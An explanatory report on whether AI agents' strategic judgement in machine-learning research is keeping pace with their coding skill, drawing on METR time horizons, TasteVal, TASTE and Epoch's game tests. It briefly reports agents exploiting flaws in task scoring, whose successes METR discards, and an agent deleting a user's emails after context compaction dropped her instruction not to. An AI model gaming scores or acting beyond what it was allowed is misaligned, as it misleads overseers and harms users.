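# Will AI agents' strategic judgement in research keep pace with their tactical skill?

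## Tactical skill and strategic judgement in research

Machine-learning researchers look for better ways to build, train and test AI models. Much of their work is engineering, which includes writing and fixing code, running experiments, plotting the results and drafting the paper. The rest consists of decisions, such as which problem to work on for the next six months, which experiment to run tonight, whether a result is real and when to give up.

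AI agents now do a good part of the engineering in research. An agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal, a browser or other copies of itself. It runs inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions and keeps it working. For research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents in the company's own laboratory completed 23% in March and 46% in October, though people there still direct the work.

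Researchers and commentators disagree about whether agents will come to match people at strategic decisions, and confusing terms make the dispute harder to follow. In autumn 2026, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reported that the best model had overtaken human experts at "experimental research taste". A few weeks later, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reported that models still lag on judgement (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models). Both findings can be right because they concern different decisions.

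### One project from start to finish

Suppose a team wants to train a small language model that handles nine languages, including Basque and Zulu. It has 40 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI training, and about 5 billion tokens, or word fragments, of raw web text full of cookie notices and spam. The team will train on 500 million of those tokens and must choose which documents to include. These details come from a sample task that Jaffe and Sherburn published to show how TasteVal works.

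The team chose that question when it could instead have looked for more Zulu text, redesigned the tokenizer that cuts text into fragments, or left small languages alone. *Strategic judgement* is choosing which problem to work on, what would count as an answer, and when to change course or stop. It also includes setting the standard of success. In the sample task, all nine languages count equally toward the score, although the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Mandarin and only 12 million of Zulu. Weighting languages by their number of speakers would make it a different project, possibly with a different winner.

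The next step is the first experiment, which in the paper's example is a deliberately simple baseline for later experiments to beat. Every language gets an equal share of about 55.5 million tokens with no filtering, and the Zulu text appears four or five times to fill its share. Deciding to spend the first hours on a baseline takes *experimental judgement*, which means choosing which experiments to run for a given problem and drawing the right conclusions from them.

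Then someone has to build the selection, launch the training run, log the loss (a measure of the model's prediction error) and fix whatever breaks. This takes *tactical skill*, the ability to carry out a specified piece of research, from coding and debugging to analysis and writing up. TasteVal's design includes a test for where tactical work begins. One model, the Researcher, describes an experiment, and another, the Coder, implements it. Before the Coder sees the description, a monitoring model checks that the Coder could follow it without making research decisions of its own, so the work left once a description passes is tactical.

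Suppose a spam filter now lowers the loss slightly. A researcher has to judge whether the improvement is real or just variation between runs. The strongest human participants in TasteVal used their first experiment to measure how much scores vary between repeated runs, and they later dismissed any single-run gain smaller than that spread. Better code would not have helped them make this judgement, which belongs to the half of experimental judgement that consists of interpreting results.

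So far the team has used standard methods. If it devises a way of selecting text that nobody has tried, and the method works, it has shown *creativity*, the ability to produce approaches that are both new and useful. Jaffe and Sherburn define "new" fairly precisely by sorting attempts into Tuned (a known recipe with adjusted settings), Composed (known parts in a combination not found in the literature), Modified (at least one known part with a changed structure) and Invented (at least one structural part that does not exist in the literature). Creativity is separate from judging which approach to pursue, and a researcher can be good at either without the other.

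Suppose the Zulu loss has barely moved after thirty hours. The filters may be bad and the team should try another, which is a matter of experimental judgement. Or 12 million tokens of Zulu may never be enough, and the project should become one about finding more. Recognising that and acting on it takes strategic judgement. But the sample task requires all training text to come from the pool and forbids translation, so an agent working on it cannot show that it would have made the right decision.

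Writing the final paper involves all three kinds of work. Drafting and plotting are tactical, and deciding which claims the evidence supports takes experimental judgement. Deciding whether the paper is about data selection or about its failure for small languages returns to the strategic question from the first day.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, hints at how much depends on a researcher's decisions. In it, 82 successive improvements have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports METR's estimate that people put in roughly 16 hours of work for each one-percent speedup, and two leading contributors' remark that most of their time went into ideas that failed. Faster coding gets a researcher through the failures sooner, while better judgement avoids some of them and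 saves the computing they would have used.

The language project is also a *verifiable task*, meaning that a program can score the result against a measure fixed in advance. In *open-ended research*, choosing the question, the method or the standard of success is part of the work. Verifiable tasks suit reinforcement learning, a training method that scores a model's many attempts and makes the behaviour behind the good scores more likely. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where solutions can be checked automatically, and that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as with a new research direction. A score in TasteVal typically takes under ten minutes to compute, but it may take years to learn whether the project was worth doing.

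Tests can be made somewhat more open-ended. In a *shadow evaluation*, an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper and the paper's authors grade the result, though they, not the agent, chose the question.

### What "research taste" includes

People in the field usually call the decision-making side of research "research taste", but they differ on what it covers. In the broadest usage, taste is whatever guides a researcher through decisions that have no obvious right answer, such as which problem to choose, which odd result to pursue, which experiment will be conclusive and what the paper's main claim should be. This usage also includes having new ideas, so it groups creativity with both kinds of judgement.

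Another usage starts from much the same definition but focuses on selection, which it divides into "strategic taste" for choosing a problem and "tactical taste" for choosing how to attack it. "Tactical taste" means what this report calls experimental judgement, though the label is easily confused with tactical skill in the sense of coding and debugging. A model found to have poor "tactical taste" could still be a superb programmer.

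Jaffe and Sherburn define taste as picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. Originality is not part of that definition, and they study it separately. They then measure only the design and the interpretation, with the problem fixed. Their yardstick is the *compute multiplier*: how many times less experimental computing a researcher needs than a reference expert to reach the same score. For a score s,

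compute multiplier = (computing the expert needs to reach s) / (computing the agent needs to reach s).

If the expert takes 20 GPU hours to reach a score and the agent takes 10, the agent's multiplier is 2. This measure is attractive because it expresses judgement in terms of GPU time, which laboratories already budget. A multiplier of 2 is equivalent to having twice the time on the same hardware. However, the measure needs a score, so it applies only after someone has decided what counts as success.

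### How fast tactical skill has grown

The best-known measure of tactical progress is METR's *time horizon*. It is the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the version that uses a 50% success rate.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the organisation posts its readings, explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do over a hundred tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of their successful times gives most tasks a length, and METR falls back on estimates for some others. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR discards successes that exploited a flaw in the scoring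 and fits a curve to the rest. With t for the human time a task takes and h for the 50% horizon, one can write the curve as

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β says how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = h the probability is one half.

β is small in practice, and this matters for how far to trust the numbers. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon on METR's original task suite as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and just 27 minutes at 80%. Put into the formula, those two figures make β about 0.6. With a curve that flat, a model that improves from 50% to 55% success at a given length gains around 40% in horizon. Small differences in performance become large differences in hours.

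METR moved to a larger suite of tasks in January 2026. In its release of Time Horizon 1.1, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 320 minutes, before correcting a curve-fitting mistake in March. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, came out at about 12 hours. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) compares these values with about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks.

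The notice was needed because the suite had too few tasks that the newest models fail. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on both sides of it. Lee reports that METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours. The lower end would put it roughly level with Opus 4.5. "At least 16 hours" for Mythos Preview is therefore best read as "beyond what the suite can measure".

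METR has since tested models on a new suite that includes far longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The lengths of the new tasks are at least partly estimates, so "a work week" is less certain than GPT-5's 3 hours. It also comes from a different set of tasks, so combining it with the earlier figures to compute a growth rate would be a mistake.

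The horizon counts as a measure of tactical skill, at least on the original suites, because METR made the tasks self-contained, tightly specified and scored by a program. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring tends to reduce both open-endedness and "the need for sensible value judgments". A long horizon does imply some experimental judgement, since nobody can complete a 12-hour machine-learning task without deciding which bug to chase and which approach to drop. But it implies very little about strategic judgement, because METR had already chosen the problem and the standard of success.

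Critics object to treating the horizon as a measure of practical ability, even for tactical work. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that 50% success is a low bar and that all the tasks come from software. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the graph with records of real work inside two companies, and finds 80% success only on tasks of around nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Part of the gap comes from how task length is measured. METR times professionals who are new to a task, and someone who knows the codebase may be several times faster, so the same work counts as shorter inside a company. Naam considers this explanation but thinks the gap is too big for it. He may well be right that practical ability is lower than the graph suggests, but ability is rising on any of these accounts, and agents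 have gone from minutes to hours on specified tasks in about three years.

METR has started to evaluate more than performance on specified tasks. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used five tasks, including a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun and a collection of rated conceptual arguments. For its November update, METR also had models design new evaluations for its staff to grade.

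### Three meanings of "keep pace"

Judgement could keep pace with tactical skill in at least three senses, and evidence that it does so in one sense is often not evidence that it does in the others.

*Level*: judgement reaches that of human experts. This is what matters to someone deciding whether people can leave the room.

*Growth*: judgement improves as fast as tactical skill does.

One prediction is that when a model improves on its predecessor in tactical skill, it also improves in judgement, and that larger tactical gains come with larger gains in judgement. If this holds, researchers can use coding scores as a proxy for judgement scores, which are much harder to get.

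AI models still perform poorly on METR's evaluation-design test, but they have improved considerably. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, yet newer models such as Opus 5.5 rate "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier rated "clearly below". The Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher who is confident of knowing better than the agents which ideas deserve attention, but not at all confident that this will last.

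The table below uses invented scores for four successive models released at equal intervals. A human expert would score 100 for both tactical skill and strategic judgement. The tactical scores are the same in every scenario, and each of the other rows shows a different way that judgement could develop across the four models.

| Invented scores | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Total growth | Level? | Growth? | Prediction? |
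|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical skill | 50 | 100 | 110 | 220 | ×4.4 | | | |
| Judgement, "level" history | 80 | 80 | 110 | 110 | ×1.4 | yes | no | no |
| Judgement, "growth" history | 10 | 11 | 40 | 44 | ×4.4 | no | yes | no |
| Judgement, "prediction" history | 50 | 60 | 61 | 73 | ×1.5 | no | no | yes |

In the "level" history, judgement passes the expert's in a single jump, at the step where tactical skill hardly changed. In the "prediction" history, judgement rises whenever tactical skill does, but by a much smaller factor, and it ends well below the expert's.

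In the "growth" history, judgement and tactical skill both increase by a factor of 4.4 from the first model to the last, so judgement ends, as it began, at one fifth of the tactical score. Measured in points, its distance from tactical skill widens from 40 to 176, while its distance from the human expert shrinks from 90 to 56. Whether the gap is closing therefore depends on whether judgement is compared with tactical skill or with the human expert, and on whether the gap is measured as a ratio or a difference.

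The correlation of about 0.8 between the logarithms of the two rows is also not good evidence that one predicts the other, because both rise over time, and any two quantities that rise over time will correlate. The test is whether they rise in the same steps. Here they do the opposite, with judgement leaping when tactical skill stalls and stalling when tactical skill doubles. Real data need the same test, with many more than three steps.

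Growth rates are also hard to compare because real tactical skill and judgement, unlike the invented scores, are measured in different units, so a doubling of task length need not equal a doubling of judgement. Jaffe and Sherburn's results show how much can depend on the unit. Frontier models' compute multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results, relative to the expert's, has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, so experimental judgement is growing either slightly faster than tactical skill or about four times more slowly, depending on which of the two measures is used. Neither measure covers how well models choose which problem to work on.

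## Whether training that improves tactical skill also improves judgement

There is no long series of scores for how well successive models choose research problems, so people who want to predict this ability reason about what causes it. They ask whether the training that made models better at coding should also have made them better at deciding what to code.

Companies train a model in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model learns to imitate an enormous collection of text, including research papers, by predicting the next token. In reinforcement learning, it then learns from scored attempts. Both stages change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. The weights normally stay fixed after release.

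### Why judgement might improve along with tactical skill

A model uses the same weights for every task. A model that has become better at predicting text about machine learning probably has a better grasp of why training runs fail. It can use that knowledge to fix a bug and to guess which experiment is worth running. If abilities depend on shared knowledge in this way, they should improve together, and judgement needs no separate training.

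Some experience fits this. amberljc (2026), a researcher writing about AI for science, reports that the hypotheses of the latest GPT and Claude models were suddenly much better, with hardly any scaffolding, and expects general models to absorb most of what developers now build by hand. Results on games are similar. Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page summarising that researcher's work at the institute, covers results on Slay the Spire, a card game in which players must give up immediate strength to build a deck that is stronger later. By October 2026, frontier models won over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest, whereas a few months earlier they could barely win. However, outsiders can't tell whether any company trained its models on such games, and if one did, the result is not evidence of transfer.

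Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, doubts that a model's abilities improve together to a useful degree. On the podcast No Priors in March 2026, he suggested asking a leading model for a joke as a simple check. Models that will work for hours on a coding task still tell the same joke they told three or four years ago, about why scientists don't trust atoms. He attributes this to companies improving whatever reinforcement learning can reward, which doesn't include jokes. The host, Sarah Guo, raised some research groups' premise that a model that gets smarter at code should get better at everything. He said this might be happening a little, but not enough to satisfy him. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes him as doubting that the gains will carry over smoothly to less measurable domains.

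Karpathy also remarked that an agent can resemble a brilliant doctoral student and a ten-year-old at once, a mixture not found in people. A manager can usually assume that an excellent programmer has some common sense about what the program is for, but that assumption may fail for an agent. Dubach, in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, gives an example from a later talk: models that excel at code and mathematics wrongly advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away, even though the car has to be there too.

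The joke is weak evidence about research. A stock joke is a model's default reply to a bare request and may be far from the best it can produce. Companies have also had little reason to improve models' jokes, whereas they have strong reasons to improve research decisions. *Revisiting bottlenecks in automated AI research* describes a closer test. Its author has asked successive models, starting with Google's PaLM 2, to re-implement his own short paper on evolving 3D shapes. Models have become much better at following instructions, using tools and debugging over long stretches, and he expects the remaining coding faults to disappear within the year. He has not yet seen a model come up with a simple, neat idea like the one in the paper. This is one person's opinion of ideas in one small area, but he has watched several generations of models attempt the same task, and their tactical skill improved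 first.

Training on long tasks may teach judgement more directly. Suppose a task involves n decisions, any of which can ruin the result, and an agent gets each one right with probability p. It then finishes the task with probability

pⁿ.

Suppose an agent completes a task only if it gets n independent decisions right, each with probability p. To succeed half the time, it needs p = 0.933 when n is 10 and p = 0.993 when n is 100, so a task with ten times as many decisions allows about a tenth of the error rate. Reinforcement learning on such tasks rewards the whole sequence of actions behind a good result, including the decision to run a quick check first or to drop an approach that wasn't working. Real agents can recover from mistakes, so the calculation doesn't strictly apply to them, but noticing a mistake early also takes judgement, which supports the argument that this training improves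 judgement.

But all of these decisions serve a goal that somebody else set, and whoever built the task normally made sure it had a solution. An agent that trains only on solvable tasks is never rewarded for concluding that a project is hopeless. Given the nine-language project, such an agent would try another filter and never question whether there was enough Zulu text. Guo complained to Karpathy about agents that waste a lot of computing on what they should have recognised as an obvious problem.

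Trainers could mix in impossible tasks and reward the agent for stopping work on them, or penalise it for the computing it uses. This should work wherever the trainer knows which tasks are impossible, but at the edge of a field nobody knows that. Long tasks therefore look like a good way to train experimental judgement, but it is doubtful that they would teach an agent to choose problems well.

A model might also supply its own rewards, because checking work is often easier than producing it. Karpathy points out that someone may have to try 10,000 changes to a training program to find a good one, but anyone can check that one by running it. If research proposals are even somewhat similar, a model that rarely writes a good proposal may still recognise one, and trainers could use its grades as the reward in reinforcement learning.

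Even a mediocre grader would help at first. Assume that the true quality of proposals and the grades they receive are jointly normal with correlation r. A model writes 100 proposals and keeps the one with the highest grade. On average its true quality lies about

2.5 × r

standard deviations above the mean. With r = 0.2 the gain is half a standard deviation, and with r = 0.8 it is two. Trainers can then train the model on the winners and start again.

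However, r will fall as training continues. Each round also rewards features the grader likes for bad reasons, such as a confident tone or fashionable vocabulary, and as proposals drift towards these features, their grades become a less accurate measure of quality. To notice the drift, trainers need a standard of quality other than the grader, which they lacked in the first place. They can tie the grader to human judgement, for instance by fine-tuning it on people's decisions about which ideas to pursue. This delays the drift but limits the agent's judgement to the quality of those decisions, at least until real outcomes are available. The agent must also be able to act on criticism, and there is a gap between agents' reviews of their own papers and the revisions that follow.

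### The missing score

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei gives the general reason for doubting that problem choice will keep up with tactical skill. Wei argues that deep learning has managed to optimise almost anything people can measure, and that being able to check solutions is equivalent to being able to build a training environment. Wei's "verifier's law" is that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is.

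Karpathy's own experience shows how well this works when a score exists. He had two decades of practice, had tuned the training of a small language model by hand, and thought little was left to gain. He then gave an agent an objective, a metric and some limits and left it running overnight. It found settings he had missed, including regularisation (a penalty that keeps some weights small) that he had forgotten to apply to one part of the model. He concluded that researchers should take themselves out of the loop in such work, but he also said that "if you can't evaluate, then you can't auto-research it".

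When the problem is fixed, experimental judgement can be scored by the compute multiplier, so verifier's law implies that it should improve quickly. The TasteVal results are consistent with this. The choice of problem could be scored by measures such as citations, adoption by other groups or the opinions of senior researchers, but citations and adoption take a long time to appear, and senior researchers disagree with each other.

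Scores can also mislead within tactical work by leaving out part of what people want. METR found that maintainers of software projects would reject roughly half of the agent-written patches that pass the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. Maintainers reject people's patches too, so not all of these rejections count against the agents. Still, the tests covered only what a program could check, and maintainers cared about a good deal more. If training on scored code does not fully teach agents what makes code acceptable to maintainers, it may not teach them what makes a research question worth asking.

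The best answer to Wei's argument is that verifiability can change. A programming problem becomes easy to check once someone writes test cases for it, and Wei notes that many tasks can be made somewhat easier to check in this way. Trainers might break the choice of a research problem into questions with checkable answers, such as whether a method will beat a baseline or whether an effect seen in a small model survives in a larger one. An agent that gets good at answering these has some of the judgement a research director needs. Whether it also develops the rest again depends on transfer, this time between kinds of judgement, and the checkable questions may well be the less important ones.

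Delay would be a difficulty even if everybody agreed on the score. Suppose that choosing directions well raises a project's chance of success from 20% to 30%. Detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance and 80% power takes about 290 projects in each group. At six months each, the 580 projects would take 290 years of work, whereas a single machine could run 580 ten-minute attempts in four days. Reinforcement learning has to cope with the same noise, although it doesn't have to pass a significance test. A well-chosen project can fail because of a bug, and training then penalises the decision to pursue it. The field also changes before the results arrive, so a choice that was right two years ago may be wrong now.

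Researchers usually get around slow feedback by using small models as stand-ins for large ones. Karpathy describes frontier laboratories as doing most of their exploration on small models and then extrapolating. Better tactical skill should help judgement indirectly here, since agents that do a week's work overnight let a laboratory find out sooner whether a direction was any good. This may be the most dependable way for tactical gains to improve judgement, because it doesn't require one skill to transfer to the other inside the model. But faster agents can't shorten the wait for a very large training run, or for other groups to try a method and decide whether they want it.

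### What the published record teaches

Models have already been trained on old papers, which record thousands of decisions with known outcomes. Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* argues that this will make models good at the wrong thing. It warns of "hypernormal science", in which prediction within existing theories keeps improving while the ability to ask new kinds of question declines. Its example is electricity and magnetism in the nineteenth century, which physicists described with a patchwork of separate laws. James Clerk Maxwell replaced these with four equations, which implied waves that nobody had yet detected and that later made radio possible. A system trained on the measurements of the time might have predicted all of them without ever arriving at radio.

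If 80% of researchers who face a certain problem would extend the standard method, a model that imitates them perfectly will propose the standard method 80% of the time. If trainers then tune it to give its most probable answer, it will do so every time. Researchers also tend to publish projects that worked and seldom describe giving up on ones that didn't, so a model trained on papers has few examples to learn from of anyone recognising a dead end.

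Maxwell's work is a hard standard, though. A language model reads about far more than measurements, including many accounts of how scientists came to abandon old theories, and reinforcement learning can lead it to depart from what it has read wherever its results can be scored. Most research is also nothing like Maxwell's. One reader of the newsletter Understanding AI, who has worked with scientists, says that extracting deep insights is about 0.1% of the job.

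The argument also applies more to creativity than to judgement, because the conventional problem is often the right one to work on. It is most convincing about dead ends, where examples really are missing from the literature. AI companies can collect those examples from the logs that agents leave after every failed run. A log shows when an agent stopped, but someone still has to judge whether stopping was right.

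### Learning during a project

In his May 2026 essay *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, Lee argues that agents lack something scientists acquire while they work. He starts by describing a small experiment in which he pasted five paragraphs of an unpublished essay he had written in 2012 into ChatGPT, which guessed two other writers. After four more paragraphs, it confidently named Lee but could not point to any feature of the prose that identified him. Its knowledge of his style was tacit, meaning it could use that knowledge but couldn't fully put it into words.

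People add to their tacit knowledge all the time. Someone who has watched hundreds of training runs can sense which ones are about to go wrong long before they can state a rule. Lee argues that a model adds to its tacit knowledge only in training. Its weights stay fixed during a project, so an agent has to keep what it learns in files or in its context window, the text a model can take in at once (about a million tokens for leading models). When the context fills up, the scaffold deletes or summarises the older parts, which is called compaction. Lee recounts a case in which a woman asked her agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete any. Compaction dropped the instruction not to delete any, and the agent began deleting emails.

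Lee compares such an agent to a job done by a different temporary worker each week. Every Friday the worker writes careful notes, and on Monday a stranger with good general training reads them. The notes contain what the worker could put into words, but not the worker's hunches. Lee thinks a remedy may require rethinking the transformer, the architecture of today's leading models, and at the very least overhauling the software around agents.

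His claim matters for strategic judgement because researchers often decide to abandon a project based on a feeling built up over months. The claim is hard to test. In a reply to readers, Lee said he would like to know whether a model could learn to recognise new authors from examples supplied after training. He is sceptical, but he does not have the large collection of unpublished writing that a test would need.

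An agent could carry experience forward in its context, in external notes or in its weights, according to a talk at the AI Engineer conference (2026), and Lee's critics see promise in each. *When Memories Get Good* argues that ordinary note-keeping should give quite useful learning over 2026 and 2027, because newer models are less prone than earlier ones to bring remembered facts into conversations where they don't belong. In a comparison by Asawa and colleagues, summarised in bhavsarpratik's *An Open Book on Recursive Self-improvement*, models that simply kept their past experience in context gained more than models with dedicated memory products, across tasks from software engineering to forecasting disease outbreaks. This result is consistent with Lee's view that written memories lose something, but harder to reconcile with his view that models learn little from what they see after training.

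Retraining agents between projects would help most. Another reader of Understanding AI suggests that people may do nothing fundamentally different from an agent that takes notes as it works and is later retrained on everything it has accumulated. Companies now release new models every few months, and many research projects last longer than that. A retrained model could also combine the experience of thousands of agents, whereas scientists can't pool their hunches this way. But Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers have to retrain a model on everything it already learned plus the new material, which is slow and expensive. Training on the new material alone tends to damage old abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls the problem "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*,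 though he has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. Yet another of Lee's readers objected that retraining helps with a task only if that task is included in the next model's training.

In Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Ou and Burnham tested the reply about notes with Earthborne Rangers. They chose this game because few people write about it, so models were unlikely to know it from training. The player explores a wilderness and can reach up to 21 objectives in the part tested. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 played it 30 times in a row. They had the rulebook and a card database, could keep notes, and knew that only the last 20% of playthroughs would count. Their scores stayed flat, far below the 20 objectives that an experienced human player reached.

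The models' choices during practice are better evidence of their judgement than their total scores. Before each playthrough the player builds a deck, and the best deck may allow twice the score of the worst. With 24 practice games and 32 broad types of deck, a sensible player would try many types. The models kept returning to a few, and their most-used type accounted for at least half of their practice games. Newer models were, if anything, worse. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1 tried four to five times as many decks as the more capable Opus 4.8. Scores had risen modestly over the previous year, but only because general improvement had raised performance on the first attempt, while the ability to learn from later attempts had not changed.

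Ou and Burnham then wrote the notes themselves and gave them to the models as a strategy guide. The guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, which supported Lee's argument because advice in words seemed to convey little of an expert's skill. Epoch later wrote a more specific guide with step-by-step instructions, which produced a larger gain. That version is close to an answer sheet, so the result shows that models can follow good notes, but not that they could have written them.

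By October the main finding of Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* had changed. The test now compares a model's score after eight practice games with its score without practice, taking the better of two scored games each time. In one setting Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice, and other frontier models gained two to three. An outside audit in July had concluded that the original set-up held models back, and Epoch accepts that the test probably doesn't measure the most they could learn. Scores also depended a good deal on when the test compacted a model's context. With earlier compaction, Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower but GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher, so a longer context is not always an advantage.

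GPT-6 Astra went further by finding a single card that gets around much of the game's difficulty. With it, Astra reached a perfect score in more than half of its attempts. Earlier models had played the card without finding this use for it, and the best of Epoch's human players had also used it. Epoch has since banned the card to measure broader learning, which is reasonable for a benchmark. The discovery is still relevant to judgement, because much of what people admire in a good researcher is the ability to spot the move that makes the rest of the work unnecessary.

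The weights were fixed in both July and October, so fixed weights can't fully explain the flat scores. The remaining part of Lee's argument is a claim about how much an agent can accumulate. The game still offers some support for that claim, because Epoch dropped its longer runs of 18 playthroughs after finding that the extra games added little.

Tests with richer feedback show more learning within a session. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave five models 134 tasks and up to 12 hours on each. Average performance S after t hours closely followed the curve

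S(t) = Smax / (1 + (tmid/t)^β),

where Smax is the level at which the curve flattens out, tmid is the time at which a model gets halfway there, and β sets the steepness. For Claude Opus 4.8 the fitted values are 0.55, 0.8 hours and 0.93, which put it at about 30% after one hour and 51% after twelve. Some of that rise may be search, since an agent that tried many variations and kept the best would also improve with time. The ceilings, between 0.34 and 0.63 for the five models, are a reminder that more hours on the same task eventually stop helping.

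ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle environments whose rules the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on the levels it completed. Its score depended heavily on the surrounding software. R&D World's *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* reports that a custom adapter raised it from 62.7% to nearly perfect. Agents can evidently work out unfamiliar rules from experience when feedback is immediate. Lee's scientist learns over months from noisy, delayed results, and none of these tests closely resembles that.

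### What each argument predicts

These arguments concern causes that nobody can observe directly, but each implies a pattern in the scores of successive models.

| Argument | Expected pattern across models | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities rise together | Judgement improves at the same releases as coding, even on decisions that no company trains for | Large coding gains with no change in such decisions |
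| Long tasks train judgement | Of two models with the same pretraining, the one with more long-task training chooses experiments better | Longer tasks completed with just as many wasted experiments |
| Models can grade their own ideas | Recognising good proposals improves first, and writing them follows | Better graders, release after release, with no better proposals |
| Reinforcement learning needs a score | The gap between scored and unscored decisions widens | Unscored decisions improve as fast as scored ones |
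| Feedback on strategy is slow | The longer the wait for an outcome, the slower the improvement | Equal gains on decisions that take a day and a year to prove right |
| Imitation favours convention | Models' choices move towards the typical researcher's and resemble each other more | Models increasingly back unpopular ideas that later succeed |
| Fixed weights block tacit knowledge | First attempts improve, while the gain from experience within a project stays small | Gains from experience that grow with each model and continue through long projects |

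Several of these patterns can appear together. For example, judgement could improve at every release and still fall further behind coding. Then both the shared-knowledge argument and the reward-signal argument would be partly right. The comparison between two models with the same pretraining is the least confounded in the table because it holds general knowledge fixed, but only the companies have such pairs of models.

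Results on scored research decisions do little to settle whether training that improves tactical skill also improves judgement. Experimental judgement on fixed problems has a score, so it should improve quickly whether training transfers or reinforcement learning improves only what it can score. Both sides would therefore have predicted TasteVal's three-month doubling. They would expect different results on decisions with no usable score at the time of training, such as which of several proposed projects will matter. Steady improvement on those decisions, at the same releases as the gains in coding, would be hard to explain without transfer.

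## Testing judgement of ideas before they are tried

The most direct way to test judgement about projects is to show a model two research proposals, ask which is better, and compare its choice with a reference answer. Random guessing gets about half of the pairs right. The model writes no code and runs no experiments, so tactical skill can't make up for poor judgement.

Judgement of untried ideas is hard to test because nobody knows for certain which of two ideas is better. For a reference answer, researchers have used the preferences of experienced colleagues, the citations a paper later collected, the journal that accepted it and the results of the experiments. A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, and a high score on any of them can reflect something other than good judgement.

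### What experienced researchers prefer

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested nineteen models on proposals for AI safety research, which studies how to prevent harm from AI systems. The project came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three proposals for each of 45 questions. One question was what research would help when a defence scores well in testing but new kinds of attack still get through.

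Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience then scored the proposals from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (typical of a full-time safety researcher). Four of them worked on each question. They first scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of these proposals. A pair qualified if one researcher, after the discussion, felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer. To estimate how well people would do, Baig and colleagues drew a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with that researcher. The proposal with the higher score matched the correct answer 77% of the time.

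Claude Fable 5 did best among the models, at 60%. Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although both are among the strongest models on long agentic tasks.

Fable 5's lead is less secure than it looks. The 95% interval for 60% of 92 pairs is

0.60 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 92), or about 50% to 70%.

The real uncertainty is larger, because the 92 pairs draw on only 50 proposals and a few of these appear in ten pairs each. Fable 5 also scored highest of the nineteen models. If nineteen models guessed independently, their scores would have a standard deviation of 5.2 points and the highest would average about 60%. The scores Baig and colleagues report have a mean of 52% and a standard deviation of 5.1 points. The headline scores alone give no good reason to rank one model above another.

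Fable 5's other results suggest some real ability. When Baig and colleagues let it reason for longer, its score rose from 48% to 60%. The same change raised its score from 46% to 58% when it had to score one proposal at a time. It also got 62% on the 52 pairs that don't include any of the four most frequent proposals. These results all use the same labels, so they don't independently confirm each other, but a model that was only guessing would be unlikely to improve with longer reasoning in both formats.

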